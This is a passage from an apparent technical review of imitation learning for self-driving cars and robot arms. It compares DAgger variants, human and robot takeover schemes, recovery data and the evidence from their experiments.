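DART was not tested on cars, where random noise can have much less effect than a learner's errors, because a learner may keep erring in the same direction. In the lane-keeping example at the start, the network steered slightly right for a whole second and moved the car 9 centimetres. Noise of the same size that changed direction at random ten times a second would mostly cancel out, typically moving the car only about 3 centimetres. To get the car 60 centimetres off course, so that the driver could show the way back, engineers would need much stronger noise or noise that keeps pushing one way. That would leave only 25 of the original 85 centimetres between the car and the lane line, at 72 km/h, and even a competent driver would be handling deliberately faulty steering. The risk may be acceptable on an empty test track, but on a public road it would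 extend to people who never agreed to take part.

Engineers have long edited the recordings to teach recovery without letting the learner take control. Laskey and colleagues recount that ALVINN's developers saw their car steer towards the edge of the road and fail to recover. Around 1990, the developers therefore added altered camera images to ALVINN's training. Software shifted and rotated the images to show the road as it would look from a car in the wrong place, and each was paired with the steering needed to return.

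The NVIDIA car that Bojarski and colleagues described in 2016 had three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras recorded roughly what the middle one would have seen if the car had been off to one side. Software generated the views in between and changed each steering label to one that would bring the car back within two seconds, so the human driver could stay in the lane while collecting examples of recovery.

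ChauffeurNet, Waymo's 2018 research system, took a top-down drawing of the road and traffic as input, so its developers could move the car in recorded data without having to synthesize camera images. They kept the start and end of a recorded driving segment, shifted the car off its path in the middle, and fitted a smooth curve through the new position. Some of the altered paths hit other cars or left the road, and the developers added penalties to train the network to avoid both.

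Edited recordings put nobody at risk and can include displacements too large to cause safely on a road. But the corrections are computed from geometry, which works best in an empty lane. If a lorry is alongside, the right way back depends on what its driver does next, and a recording can't show how that driver would have responded to a car in the displaced position. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes replaying recorded data as insufficient for this reason and calls large-scale closed-loop simulation critical.

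### Robot arms in 2026

DART requires the human to work against the noise and the engineers to guess α. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) avoids both by adding noise after the human has finished. The method partly scrambles a recorded expert movement with noise and has the learner, a diffusion policy, clean it up. More noise makes the result reflect the policy more and the expert less. Wang and Kantor run blends of different strengths in simulation, measure how far each settles from the recorded path, and extrapolate to estimate how far the policy would settle from it acting alone. This estimate replaces α. Software then picks arm positions around the recorded path, spread according to the estimate, and computes a smooth movement back from each.

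The simulated tests compared calibrated noise with plain cloning, HG-DAgger (in which a human takes over from the learner when they see fit), and HG-DAgger plus various fixed amounts of noise. A path-planning program stood in for the human. With a three-jointed arm on a flat plane, cloning succeeded 68.0% of the time. After five rounds, HG-DAgger reached 87.3%, calibrated noise 89.3%, and the best fixed noise 89.2%. Calibration therefore saves engineers from searching for a good noise level but doesn't improve on what the search would find. The best noise level also fell as the policy improved, so a fixed setting that helps in the first round can hurt by the fifth.

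On a harder task, reaching past obstacles to an engine lever, calibrated noise scored 68.8% and 63.4% in two rounds, against 57.4% and 58.1% for HG-DAgger. The standard errors were 4 to 6 points, so the second difference could easily be due to chance. The safety gain is also limited because the method adds noise to recordings of takeovers, and collecting those still requires letting an unfinished policy control the arm.

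*HIL-UMI* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require a running robot. An operator performs the task with a handheld gripper that carries a camera, while the current policy uses the camera images to predict what it would do, but its predictions are not carried out. Software scores ten predictions by taking their average distance from the operator's movement and subtracting half the average distance between the predictions. Suppose two ways of grasping a cup are 2 units apart and the operator uses one of them. If the predictions are split evenly between the two, the score is about 0.4. If all ten match the other way, the score is 2. When the score exceeds 1.2, the operator records a new demonstration from that point to the end of the subtask.

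Han and colleagues tested HIL-UMI on a real arm, running each version of the policy ten times on each of four tasks, including folding a towel and stamping inside a marked box. Scores went up to 100, with partial credit. Fine-tuning on more ordinary demonstrations helped only a little, whereas HIL-UMI raised the score for stacking a cube from 84 to 100 in three rounds. On clearing a table, the only task where they also ran HG-DAgger, HIL-UMI finished about five points higher. Collecting each frame of data took 73 milliseconds with HIL-UMI, compared with 413 for HG-DAgger and 42 for ordinary demonstrations.

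Those gains come only partly from the collection method. HIL-UMI also trains a second network to estimate progress on the task and uses the estimates to mark the more useful demonstrations. Results were markedly worse without that network. Because the human's hand determines what the camera sees, the software can detect a disagreement but can't determine where the policy would have gone next. A small, repeated error could stay below the threshold at every moment and still carry a real robot arm off course.

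### Learning to drive in simulation

Simulation can show where an error leads without endangering anyone. Xiaomi EV's *DriveZero* (2026) first trained a teacher policy by reinforcement learning, without copying human driving. Human recordings supplied only the starting scenes and destinations. The teacher received the exact positions of everything around it and trained in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once for about 21 hours, with penalties for serious failures such as collisions. *DriveZero* then trained a camera-based student to copy the paths the teacher would take from recorded scenes.

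The student never drives during its training, so it is itself a product of cloning, with a program as the demonstrator. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short planned paths in recorded scenes, the version trained with extra simulated scenes scored higher overall than the human drivers:

| | Human driver | *DriveZero* with extra scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 100 | 99.2 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 100 | 99.4 |
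| Keeping enough time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Overall | 94.8 | 95.3 |

All of the advantage comes from progress. The student scored lower on each of the three safety measures, so the headline result isn't evidence that it drives more safely than a person.

A smaller student scored 93.92 when trained to copy humans and 93.61 when trained to copy the teacher on the same scenes. Its score rose to 94.41 only when the teacher's demonstrations for alternative destinations were added to the training data. So the teacher's main advantage over the human recordings was that it could demonstrate routes nobody had driven.

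The student scored 39.4 on HUGSIM, a closed-loop test, close to the 38.5 scored by GigaPixel, a camera policy trained with DAgger in a simplified simulator. Adding 237,000 simulated scenes outside the normal range of driving raised the student's score to 46.6, so the student seems to have benefited from wider coverage even though it never practised in those scenes.

Xiaomi EV has also deployed a version of the teacher, retrained on the company's own recordings, in a small fleet of cars in real traffic. *DriveZero* describes a demonstration on a crowded city road but gives no count of failures or takeovers, so the results don't show how safe the deployed version is on real roads.

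## HG-DAgger: a human driver takes over a test car

In DAgger, the expert often gives commands that the machine doesn't carry out. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this works badly when the expert is a person. In their version, Human-Gated DAgger, the learner drives until a human decides the car is getting into danger. The human then has sole control until they choose to hand it back.

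### Steering a car that only sometimes obeys

The drone pilot who labelled data for Ross and colleagues tended to turn too far, because the drone didn't respond to the joystick. Kelly and colleagues expect a similar problem when DAgger's mixing probability β is between 0 and 1, because random switching between the driver and the learner will feel like steering lag. A driver who turns the wheel and sees too little response will probably turn it further. Drivers may also adapt to the odd steering over time and teach the learner habits they don't have in an ordinary car.

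Switching control between the human and the learner can destabilise the car, even if each would keep it steady alone. Aviation has a related problem called pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections keep overshooting and the aircraft swings back and forth. Pilots who notice that an automatic system has reduced their control tend to correct harder, and the system then works against them.

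A higher β should improve the labels and safety during training, but it brings DAgger closer to behaviour cloning. Kelly and colleagues see no clear way to choose a good β in advance, and testing values on a real car is expensive and risky. They also doubt that every task has a β that gives good enough labels and safety without making DAgger too much like behaviour cloning.

The HG-DAgger paper does not measure how much switching control back and forth degrades the labels. The block-pushing study by Laskey and colleagues gives some support for this effect, because people's labels matched their own actions poorly, but it did not involve switching control.

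### Recording only the recoveries

The policy that controls the car in round i is

πᵢ(x) = g(x) π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) π_N(o)

where π_H is the human and π_N is the learner. The gate g is 1 in situations the human judges unsafe and 0 in all others. The symbol x stands for the full situation and o for the part of it that the learner's inputs describe, so the human can react to things the learner can't detect.

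The computer stores the learner's inputs and the human's actions only while g is 1. If the learner drifts 60 centimetres to the right and the driver brings the car back, the training set gains examples of steering left at 60, 40 and 20 centimetres. The drift itself adds no examples, whereas DAgger would have labelled every moment of it. HG-DAgger therefore lacks labels for much of the learner's own path, but the labels it does collect come from someone who is actually driving. As in DAgger, each round ends with retraining on all the data collected so far.

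The takeovers also calibrate a warning signal. The learner is an ensemble, meaning several neural networks that learn the same task. They tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones. Kelly and colleagues turn the disagreement into a "doubt" score:

d(o) = ‖diag(C)‖₂

C is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs, and its diagonal entries are the variances of each output. If the networks' steering commands have a variance of 0.03 and their speed commands 0.04, the doubt is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

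Each time the human takes over, the computer logs the doubt at that moment. The threshold τ is the average of the last quarter of the log, so after 40 takeovers it is the average of the last ten entries. The average leaves out the early entries because they come from badly trained policies and are less relevant to the finished one.

Kelly and colleagues used the doubt score to predict where the finished policy would drive badly, not to decide who drives during training. They suggested that a later system could use it to switch to a more cautious controller. EnsembleDAgger, an earlier method, used a doubt score to determine when the learner could act, but its developers gave no procedure for setting the threshold.

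### Weaving between stationary cars

The task was to drive along a two-lane, one-way road, weaving between stationary cars placed about 30 metres apart, each in a randomly chosen lane. Each lane was three metres wide. The learner set the steering angle and speed using seven numbers rather than camera images. These included the car's speed and heading and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane.

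Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labelled moments of human driving. Each then collected 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds, except that HG-DAgger collected fewer in the last round because the learner could by then avoid danger without the human's help.

For DAgger, β started at 0.85 and shrank by a factor of 0.85 each round, so it was still 0.44 in the fifth and last round. If each decision is a separate draw, control switched between the human and the policy at about a quarter of decisions in the first round and about half in the last. The experiment therefore severely tested a human's tolerance for switching. It did not include the version of DAgger that sets β to zero after the first round, which Ross and colleagues had found often works best.

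In simulation, the researchers tested each policy on the same eight obstacle layouts. HG-DAgger's rates of collision and road departure fell faster and more steadily than those of the other two methods. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, and Kelly and colleagues suggest that the perceived lag was degrading the labels by then.

They then trained and tested policies on an MG-GS car supplied by the Chinese carmaker SAIC. The road and the obstacles existed only in software. A human driver who could see them used a second steering wheel and set of pedals, taking over by turning the wheel and handing back control by pressing a button. A separate safety driver monitored the car throughout. The finished policies drove five fixed layouts:

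| | Collisions | Road departures | Distance from human steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.117 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.106 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

The last column compares the distribution of steering angles with the human driver's, and a lower value means the two are more alike. A road departure means the car's centre of mass left the road.

Kelly and colleagues warn that the small amount of test data limits the statistical significance of these results, and they treat them mainly as a sign that the method deserves further trials. The collision rates imply that the cloned policy and DAgger's each covered only about a kilometre. A policy that averages one collision per kilometre would still have about a 37% chance of driving a kilometre without one, so the difference between one collision and none is very weak evidence that the policies differ. The difference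 between six departures and none is less likely to be due to chance, but the six may share a single cause.

The researchers tested the doubt score in simulation, which allowed many more runs. They started the finished policy in some situations with doubt below the threshold and in others with doubt above it. Starts below the threshold led to 0.6 collisions per kilometre, against 7.5 for starts above it. Road departures were 20 times rarer after low-doubt starts, and the car got back onto the road in 1.6 seconds on average instead of 3.7. How the researchers chose the starting positions may partly explain the difference. The positions lay up to six metres either side of the median, which on a road with two three-metre lanes seems to include places already off the road.

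The main argument for HG-DAgger is safety during training, but Kelly and colleagues don't report how many collisions or near misses occurred while the learner practised. They argue that the human will step in, and say in a footnote that the method is unsuitable wherever a human can't quickly recognise danger and react to it. That excludes many situations in fast traffic. The method also assumes that the driver is still paying attention, and the safety driver in the fatal Tempe crash of 2018 was not.

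A later experiment separates the effect of HG-DAgger's choice of data from the problem of human labels, because its expert was a path-following program. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Imitation Learning-based Control Policies for Autonomous Racing*, trained policies in a simulator for a one-tenth-scale race car. The program took over whenever its speed or steering command differed from the learner's by more than a set amount. Each method received 20,000 labels. On a real track at three metres per second, HG-DAgger's policy drove 37.7 metres, compared with 6.4 for cloning and 8.5 for DAgger. None of the three completed a lap. Lag doesn't affect a program's labels as it does a human's, so spoiled labels can't explain DAgger's result. HG-DAgger probably did better because it collected labels where the learner was most wrong. However, it did poorly as a baseline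 in the driving tests of HACO, a later method that also learns from takeovers.

### The jolt at takeover

Taking over a robot arm is harder than taking over a car by turning its steering wheel, because the operator's hand is usually in a different position from the robot's. If the arm is pressing on something, the operator also has to reproduce the right force immediately. Otherwise the arm jerks, and the recording includes an unintended movement. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, add that an operator who takes over completely can no longer tell what the policy was about to do. The operator may then finish the task in their own way, through positions the learner would never reach, and those recordings are of little help in fixing the learner's mistakes.

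One remedy is to keep the operator's controls aligned with the robot. In *RoboCopilot*, Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025) built a two-armed mobile robot and a pair of smaller control arms with nearly the same joints. While the policy runs, motors move the control arms to match the robot's, so the operator can take hold of them at any moment and start from the robot's current pose. The robot then follows the control arms, and the operator feels a reduced version of the forces on the robot.

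The robot's hardest industrial task was to pick up a metal beam, drive to a bin and drop the beam in. A policy cloned from 20 recorded runs succeeded 58.3% of the time, while one trained from scratch on 20 runs, half of them with human takeovers, succeeded 91.7% of the time. After training on 45 runs of a four-step task in a toy kitchen, a cloned policy never completed the whole sequence and an interactive one completed it 30% of the time. The human operated the robot for only 52% of the steps in the interactive runs, but still had to watch the rest. These results show that corrections helped, but Wu and colleagues did not compare the mirrored controls with ordinary ones, so it is unclear how much the smooth takeover contributed.

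Robot hands make the problem worse. An operator typically controls one with a sensor glove, and the robot's fingers copy the operator's. If the robot is gripping a drill while the operator's hand is relaxed, switching control to the glove opens the robot's fingers and the drill falls. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by having the robot copy only how far the operator's fingers have moved since the takeover, so the robot hand stays still if the operator's hand does.

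This reduced the sudden change in the hand's commands by 99.8% on a task with a bread clip. In a separate test of picking up small parts, with the human in control from the start, failed grasps fell from eight to one over ten trials (the 87.5% reduction in the paper's abstract), and the average time fell from 52.9 to 42.8 seconds. But operators pressed a drill's trigger in only eight of ten trials, compared with all ten using ordinary glove control. When the robot copies relative movements, its fingers no longer match the operator's exactly, which matters when pressing a small button the operator can't feel.

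Li and colleagues also compared one hour of these corrections with one hour of new demonstrations as extra training data. Policies trained with the corrections scored 19% better on average across three long tasks, with ten test runs per task. This comparison didn't include corrections with sudden jumps, so it doesn't measure how much worse they would have been.

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, keep the direct copying but prepare the operator and robot for the switch in control. The operator first returns the robot to a pose from the last five seconds, before the mistake grew. A screen then helps them match their hand to the robot's, and the robot's fingers move gradually from the old command to the new one over two seconds. Without this preparation, each correction would begin with the operator realigning their hand,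 and the learner would copy that. After this training, the robot succeeded in 20 of 20 trials on each of three marker-pen tasks out of five, including writing a word. The researchers could not use this method for turning the pen within one hand, because moving the fingers back doesn't return the pen to its earlier position. A car has the same limitation, because moving it back wouldn't return the surrounding traffic to its earlier position.

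### Keeping the learner partly in control

The other approach is to let the policy continue acting while the human corrects it. In *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the robot executes a weighted average of the two commands during a takeover:

π(x) = (1 − α) π_H(x) + α π_N(o)

The weight α is close to 1 when the two commands point the same way, the policy is in a familiar situation and the human pushes the controller gently. If the commands agree perfectly and the policy is fully confident, a push at 20% of full strength leaves the policy with about 91% of the control, and a push at 80% leaves it with less than 1%. The weight moves towards its new value over several steps. HG-DAgger is the special case in which α drops to zero whenever the human takes over.

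After five rounds of corrections on a real arm, the policy trained on blended data scooped almonds into a bag in 50% of tests, compared with 15% for HG-DAgger. For putting a can in a cupboard, the success rates were 70% and 40%. Blending also made changes of control 57% smoother, even though both methods gradually phased in the human's commands, and the recorded corrections were 14% closer to movements already in the training data. Two of the researchers supplied these corrections. When 14 people with little robotics experience supplied them instead, blending still gave the better policy in three of four comparisons, but the improvements were smaller. The HG-DAgger policy trained on their almond-scooping corrections never completed the task.

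The human in *BlenDAgger* decides when to step in and can get nearly full control by pushing harder, so these results may conflict less than they seem to with Kelly and colleagues' warning about sharing control. The 14 participants noticed no difference in smoothness and reported no clear difference in workload.

Blending slightly delays the robot's response to the human. Smith and colleagues measured how long the robot took to come within 20% of the speed and direction the human wanted. The median was 0.20 seconds with blending and 0.15 with HG-DAgger. With α fixed at one half, it rose to 1.15 seconds. Compared with HG-DAgger, a car moving at 20 metres per second would travel an extra metre before responding with blending and an extra 20 metres with the fixed blend, so a blending rule that is harmless on a slow arm could be dangerous on a road.

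Xu and colleagues combine the policy's commands with physical force from the operator, who pushes a handle on the end of the robot arm while the policy keeps running. The arm gives way like a spring, so a push of ten newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, moves it about a centimetre off the policy's path. A force sensor records the contact. A small second network, called a residual policy, then learns to add similar corrections to the original policy's commands and to predict how hard the robot should press.

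With 50 corrected runs, success at tipping books upright on a shelf rose from 40% to 100%, and success at fitting a belt over two pulleys rose from 20% to 70%, in 20 trials each. The same residual policy trained on full takeovers scored 45 points lower on the books and 30 points lower on the belt, and it sometimes made large, jerky movements. This is good evidence that the style of correction matters, because the policy design and the number of corrected runs were the same. Force sensing also mattered, as the best policy without it scored 45 points lower on the books. The interface requires a person to keep a hand on a moving arm while an unfinished policy controls it, which is acceptable partly because the arm is springy.

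In *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the robot stops when the force it measures differs too much from what its policy predicted, and a human shows it how to insert the plug. Software then smooths the transition by bending the last part of the robot's path to join the human's. Across five plug-insertion tasks, two of them simulated, this approach succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 31.6% for HG-DAgger and 27.6% for plain cloning. HG-DAgger did worse than cloning on two of the real plugs, succeeding 36% of the time against 64% on one and 12% against 24% on the other.

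Huang and colleagues attribute HG-DAgger's poor results to the break between the robot's path and the human's. Their test of the parts of their own method, on one simulated plug, suggests that joining the paths smoothly helps only a little. Leaving out the smooth join reduced success from 96% to 92%, or two trials in 50. The software also generated labels for the rest of the robot's failed path, each directing the robot towards the nearest point on the human's path. Without those labels, success was 42%. They cover situations the learner reached by itself, which the expert labels in DAgger but not in HG-DAgger.

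## ThriftyDAgger: the robot decides when to ask for help

HG-DAgger needs a person to watch the learner the whole time. Robot gating removes that need, so one person could look after several robots. Safety then depends on a program's estimate of when the learner is about to fail. The program can underestimate the danger and let the robot fail with nobody watching (a missed failure), or overestimate it and interrupt someone unnecessarily (a false alarm).

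ThriftyDAgger, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2021, builds on three earlier ways of deciding when to ask.

### SafeDAgger, EnsembleDAgger and LazyDAgger

Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced SafeDAgger in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained a second network to predict whether the learner's steering would differ from the expert's by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. By that limit, about a fifth of the first training examples were unsafe. Whenever the second network predicted an unsafe state, the expert took over, and only those states were added to the training set.

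The expert was a program in a racing simulator that could read the exact positions of the other cars. With this gate, even a cloned policy completed its laps on three test tracks, with the expert driving 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy completed the laps alone. DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of labels, which the researchers had picked at random from a much larger collection.

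The second network doesn't look at the camera image directly. It uses features that the driving network has already computed from the image, so if the driving network has never learned to detect cyclists, the gate may have little to detect them with either. A steering difference is also a crude measure of danger. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, point out that a small deviation from the expert can cause a crash near a wall, while a large one may be harmless in open space. Their rule lets the learner act only if

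‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ

where ā is the average action proposed by an ensemble of networks, a* is the expert's action and σ² is the variance of the networks' proposals. This variance is the doubt for which HG-DAgger later calibrated a threshold. Menda and colleagues assume that experts keep well away from danger, so the situations least familiar to the networks are probably the closest to it.

The first condition compares the learner with the expert, so a person would still have to supply an action whenever doubt was low. Menda and colleagues wanted to make training safer, not to save the expert's time. Their assumption is also wrong when a task requires the expert to work close to failure. For example, a robot learning to push a plug into a socket has seen the last centimetre in every demonstration, so its doubt is low there, even though a small error would ruin the attempt.

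Both rules can also switch control back and forth rapidly when an estimate hovers around its threshold. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure what this costs the supervisor:

B = L·C + D

C is the number of switches in either direction, L is the time each switch takes, and D is the time the supervisor spends operating the robot. Suppose a switch takes as long as 15 actions, because the supervisor has to stop other work and see what the robot is doing. Ten takeovers of two actions each then take as long as 320 actions in total, while two takeovers of ten actions each take as long as 80.

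LazyDAgger therefore uses two thresholds. The robot asks for help when the predicted difference between its action and the human's exceeds the higher one, and takes control back only when the difference falls below the lower one. While the human is in control, the computer can compare the learner's proposed actions with the human's directly, so it doesn't need a prediction. LazyDAgger also adds noise to the human's commands, as DART does, to record a wider range of recoveries. On three simulated walking and running tasks, with trained networks as supervisors, it needed on average 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. The reduction was also 60% on a real robot handling fabric.

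### Novelty, risk and a budget

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) keeps the ensemble and the pair of thresholds, and adds an estimate of whether the robot will finish its task. The paper calls the ensemble's disagreement "novelty". Five networks each propose an action, and novelty is the variance of their proposals for each part of the action (such as sideways movement or rotation), averaged over the parts.

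Risk comes from a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the chance that the robot will eventually succeed if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy. Training moves the estimate towards

- 1, if s is a state in which the task is finished
- γ Q(s′, π(s′)) otherwise, where s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the robot would take there.

The discount γ is 0.9999, so a state 100 steps before a guaranteed success gets a value of about 0.99. A state from which the robot never succeeds gets a value near zero. Risk is 1 − Q. In the plug example, novelty in the last centimetre would be low, but risk would be high if the robot usually jams the plug there.

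To learn to recognize failure, the value function also needs recordings of the learner acting alone. Hoque and colleagues collected ten of these runs after every 2,000 steps of training in simulation, and five after every 500 steps on a real robot. The gate doesn't protect these runs, so improving it can't remove the risk they add to training.

The rules for switching control are:

- **Asking for help.** The robot asks if novelty exceeds δ_h or risk exceeds β_h.
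- **Handing back.** The robot resumes control when its proposed action differs from the human's by less than δ_r and risk is below β_r.

The computer sets these four thresholds from past data. Engineers choose a budget α, the share of time steps at which the robot should ask for help, and the computer sets δ_h and β_h at the values that a share α of the robot's past states exceeded. It sets β_r at the median of the past risk scores and δ_r at the average difference between the robot's and the human's actions in states where the human was in control.

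Suppose the robot has visited 1,000 states and the budget is 1%. The computer sorts the states' risk scores. The ten highest are above 0.80 and the eleventh is 0.80, so β_h is 0.80. The median, 0.35, becomes β_r. Sorting the novelty scores in the same way gives a δ_h of 0.04.

On its next run, the robot wedges a ring against the side of the peg it should go over. It has been in this position before, so novelty is only 0.01, but risk is 0.86 and the robot asks for help. The human pulls the ring free, and risk drops to 0.50. This level would not have triggered a request, but it is still above 0.35, so the human keeps control. The robot resumes once risk is below 0.35 and its proposed actions are closer than usual to the human's.

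Because novelty and risk each have a budget of 1%, the robot could ask for help in up to 2% of states. In the simulated experiment below, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. The risk threshold of 0.80 comes from the budget, not from a judgment that a one-in-five chance of success is acceptable. If the robot were much worse at the task, the same budget would set a higher threshold, and the robot would continue without help in states where it was more likely to fail.

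### Threading a ring and routing a cable

In the simulated task, a robot arm picked up a ring and placed it over a cylinder. Every interactive method started from the same 30 demonstrations and then trained for 10,000 steps with a person at a keyboard. The simulation waited for each key press, so slow reactions did not hurt performance.

| | Successes alone after training, out of 100 | Takeovers per successful training run | Human actions in total, with demonstrations | Successful training runs |
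|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | – | 4,004 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 3.89 | 4,227 | 48 of 73 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 1.46 | 3,683 | 37 of 67 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 1.49 | 4,392 | 83 of 83 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 0.88 | 6,840 | 76 of 86 |

Without either the novelty test or the risk test, ThriftyDAgger's success rate fell to 49%. When the finished policy could still ask for help, it succeeded in all 20 trials.

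Hoque and colleagues conclude that the robot chose moments at least as informative as those a knowledgeable human would choose. The amount of data could also explain the result. Excluding the 2,687 human actions in the demonstrations, ThriftyDAgger trained on 4,153 corrective actions and HG-DAgger on 1,705, because ThriftyDAgger interrupted the human less often but kept them in control for much longer. On a harder block-stacking task, ThriftyDAgger again used more human actions but scored 52% to HG-DAgger's 56%. A cloned policy with twice as many demonstrations scored 5% on that task, so the evidence for corrections is stronger than the evidence for letting the robot choose when to ask for them.

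The physical task was to guide a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs with a da Vinci surgical robot, using small camera images. The policy cloned from 25 demonstrations failed all 15 trials. HG-DAgger succeeded in 10 and ThriftyDAgger in 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The interactive methods added only 22% to 25% more human actions, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the cloned policy's failure. Software kept the gripper out of a one-centimetre circle around each peg, so the experiment didn't test whether the gate could prevent collisions.

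### Three robots and a card game

Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots on the ring task. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching memory game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead of playing.

| Average per session | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
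| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Pairs of cards found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Share of the session spent operating a robot | 67% | 73% | 68% | 58% |

Participants rated ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger as less mentally demanding and less frustrating than HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. They found it hard to keep track of three robots under HG-DAgger and complained that SafeDAgger kept interrupting them in nearly identical situations.

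This is direct evidence that robot gating can reduce supervision load, but even with ThriftyDAgger, people spent more than half of a roughly ten-minute session operating robots. The study provides little evidence about whether people stay ready to help when requests are rare, because participants received one every minute or two.

When several robots share a supervisor, a sensible request for help can go unanswered because the supervisor is busy. In this study, the robots waited in a queue and the person helped them in the order they had asked. Fleet-DAgger, a later method that Hoque also helped develop, is designed for a few humans and many robots. It ranks the robots by how urgently they need attention and sends the available people to the most urgent ones, so a robot close to failure doesn't have to wait behind one that asked earlier. Some robots still have to wait when more need help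 than there are people available.

Waiting for help is safe only if the robot can stop, which Hoque and colleagues state as an assumption of LazyDAgger. A robot arm can usually hold still, but a car in moving traffic can't. Zhang and Cho trained a version of their gate to predict the learner's deviation one second ahead, and report a similar trend in the results. But their expert was a program that could take over instantly, while a person in the middle of a card game would first have to look up and work out what was happening.

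### When the robot is confidently wrong

The robot can ask for help only with the failures its gate predicts. Disagreement among networks is an unreliable sign of failure, because networks trained on the same demonstrations can all learn the same mistake. For example, if the car ahead starts moving in every recording of a light turning green, all five networks may learn to follow it. They will then agree even when they follow it through a red light.

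The training runs on the ring task give a rough idea of how often a gate misses failures. No run failed with HG-DAgger's human supervisor. Although a human was available throughout, ThriftyDAgger failed in 10 of 86 runs, SafeDAgger in 25 of 73 and LazyDAgger in 30 of 67. In some of these runs the robot may have asked for help too late rather than been confidently wrong, because any run unfinished after 175 actions counted as a failure. The experiment doesn't measure false alarms, since nobody recorded whether the robot would have succeeded without the help it requested.

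Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), in *ASKDAGGER*, measure both kinds of error. Their robot shows the teacher what it plans to do whenever it asks for help, and the teacher approves the plan or corrects it. The answer reveals whether the request was necessary. Sensitivity is the share of the learner's mistakes that trigger a request, and specificity is the share of its correct plans that go ahead without one. Engineers can set a target, such as a sensitivity of 90%, and ASkDAgger keeps adjusting the threshold to meet it. ThriftyDAgger's budget instead fixes how often the robot asks, however good or bad it has become. (The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism, a later method related to HACO, also lets requests become rarer as the learner improves.)

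The difficulty is that the teacher's answers cover only the plans the robot was unsure about. A confident mistake produces no request and so no label. ASkDAgger deals with this in two ways:

1. The robot asks about a random share p of its plans even when it is confident. If the threshold alone catches a share s of the mistakes, the total caught is s + p(1 − s). With s = 0.875 and p = 0.2, that is 90%.
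2. Software fits a curve relating uncertainty to the chance of a mistake, and uses it to estimate how many unchecked plans were wrong.

Luijkx and colleagues tested the method most thoroughly on recognising handwritten digits, a task that is easy to repeat. With a target of 90%, the method caught 89.9% of mistakes. Without the estimates for unchecked answers, it caught only 62.8%. So if a gate's miss rate is measured only on the cases where it asked for help, it can appear to miss a tenth of mistakes while actually missing more than a third.

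The published figures imply that catching half of the mistakes meant asking for help needlessly on about 19% of correct answers, and catching 90% meant doing so on about 45%. If a robot with the same error rates made 1,000 decisions and 50 were wrong, it would ask for help about 476 times to catch 45 mistakes. About nine in ten of those requests would be unnecessary, and the supervisor may start approving plans without looking.

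ASkDAgger also stayed close to its target on a real arm that inserted bolts into a model engine. The teacher took an average of 3.7 seconds to approve a plan and 7.0 seconds to indicate the right bolt and hole. That is practical when the robot makes a few large decisions a minute, but not for steering, where the policy may issue ten or more commands a second. Random checks are also better for measuring confident mistakes than for preventing them, since with p at 0.2, four out of five still go ahead.

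TubeDAgger avoids relying on the learner's confidence at all. Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, run the expert many times before training starts and compute a "reach-tube", a region around the expert's path that should contain the states the expert is likely to be in at each moment. During training, the computer measures how far the current state is from the centre of the tube:

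d = ‖A_t(s_t − c_t)‖ / r_t

Here s_t is the state at time t, c_t is the centre of the tube and r_t is its radius. The matrix A_t scales each direction according to how much the expert's runs vary in it. A state on the tube's surface has d = 1. With thresholds of 0.9 and 0.7, the expert takes over when d rises above 0.9 and hands control back when d falls below 0.7. The expert takes over from a learner that leaves the expert's usual path even if the learner is completely confident.

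The tube detects the state a mistake leads to, so it can't stop an action that does immediate damage, such as letting go of a glass. It also has to match each state with the right moment in the expert's run. If a car waits 30 seconds at a red light, the computer will compare its position with the expert's position 30 seconds further along the route. If the tube is too narrow, the learner hardly ever acts and the method reverts to behaviour cloning.

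The tests were all in simulation, with trained networks as experts. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running figure, the method needed 84 switches to learn the task, compared with 536 for LazyDAgger and 109 for EnsembleDAgger. (An appendix gives different counts, but the order is the same.) Its final reward was 9,135, lower than LazyDAgger's 10,197 and EnsembleDAgger's 10,790. Lemmel and colleagues report rewards and switches for these tasks but not falls or collisions, so the tube's effect on safety during training remains largely untested.

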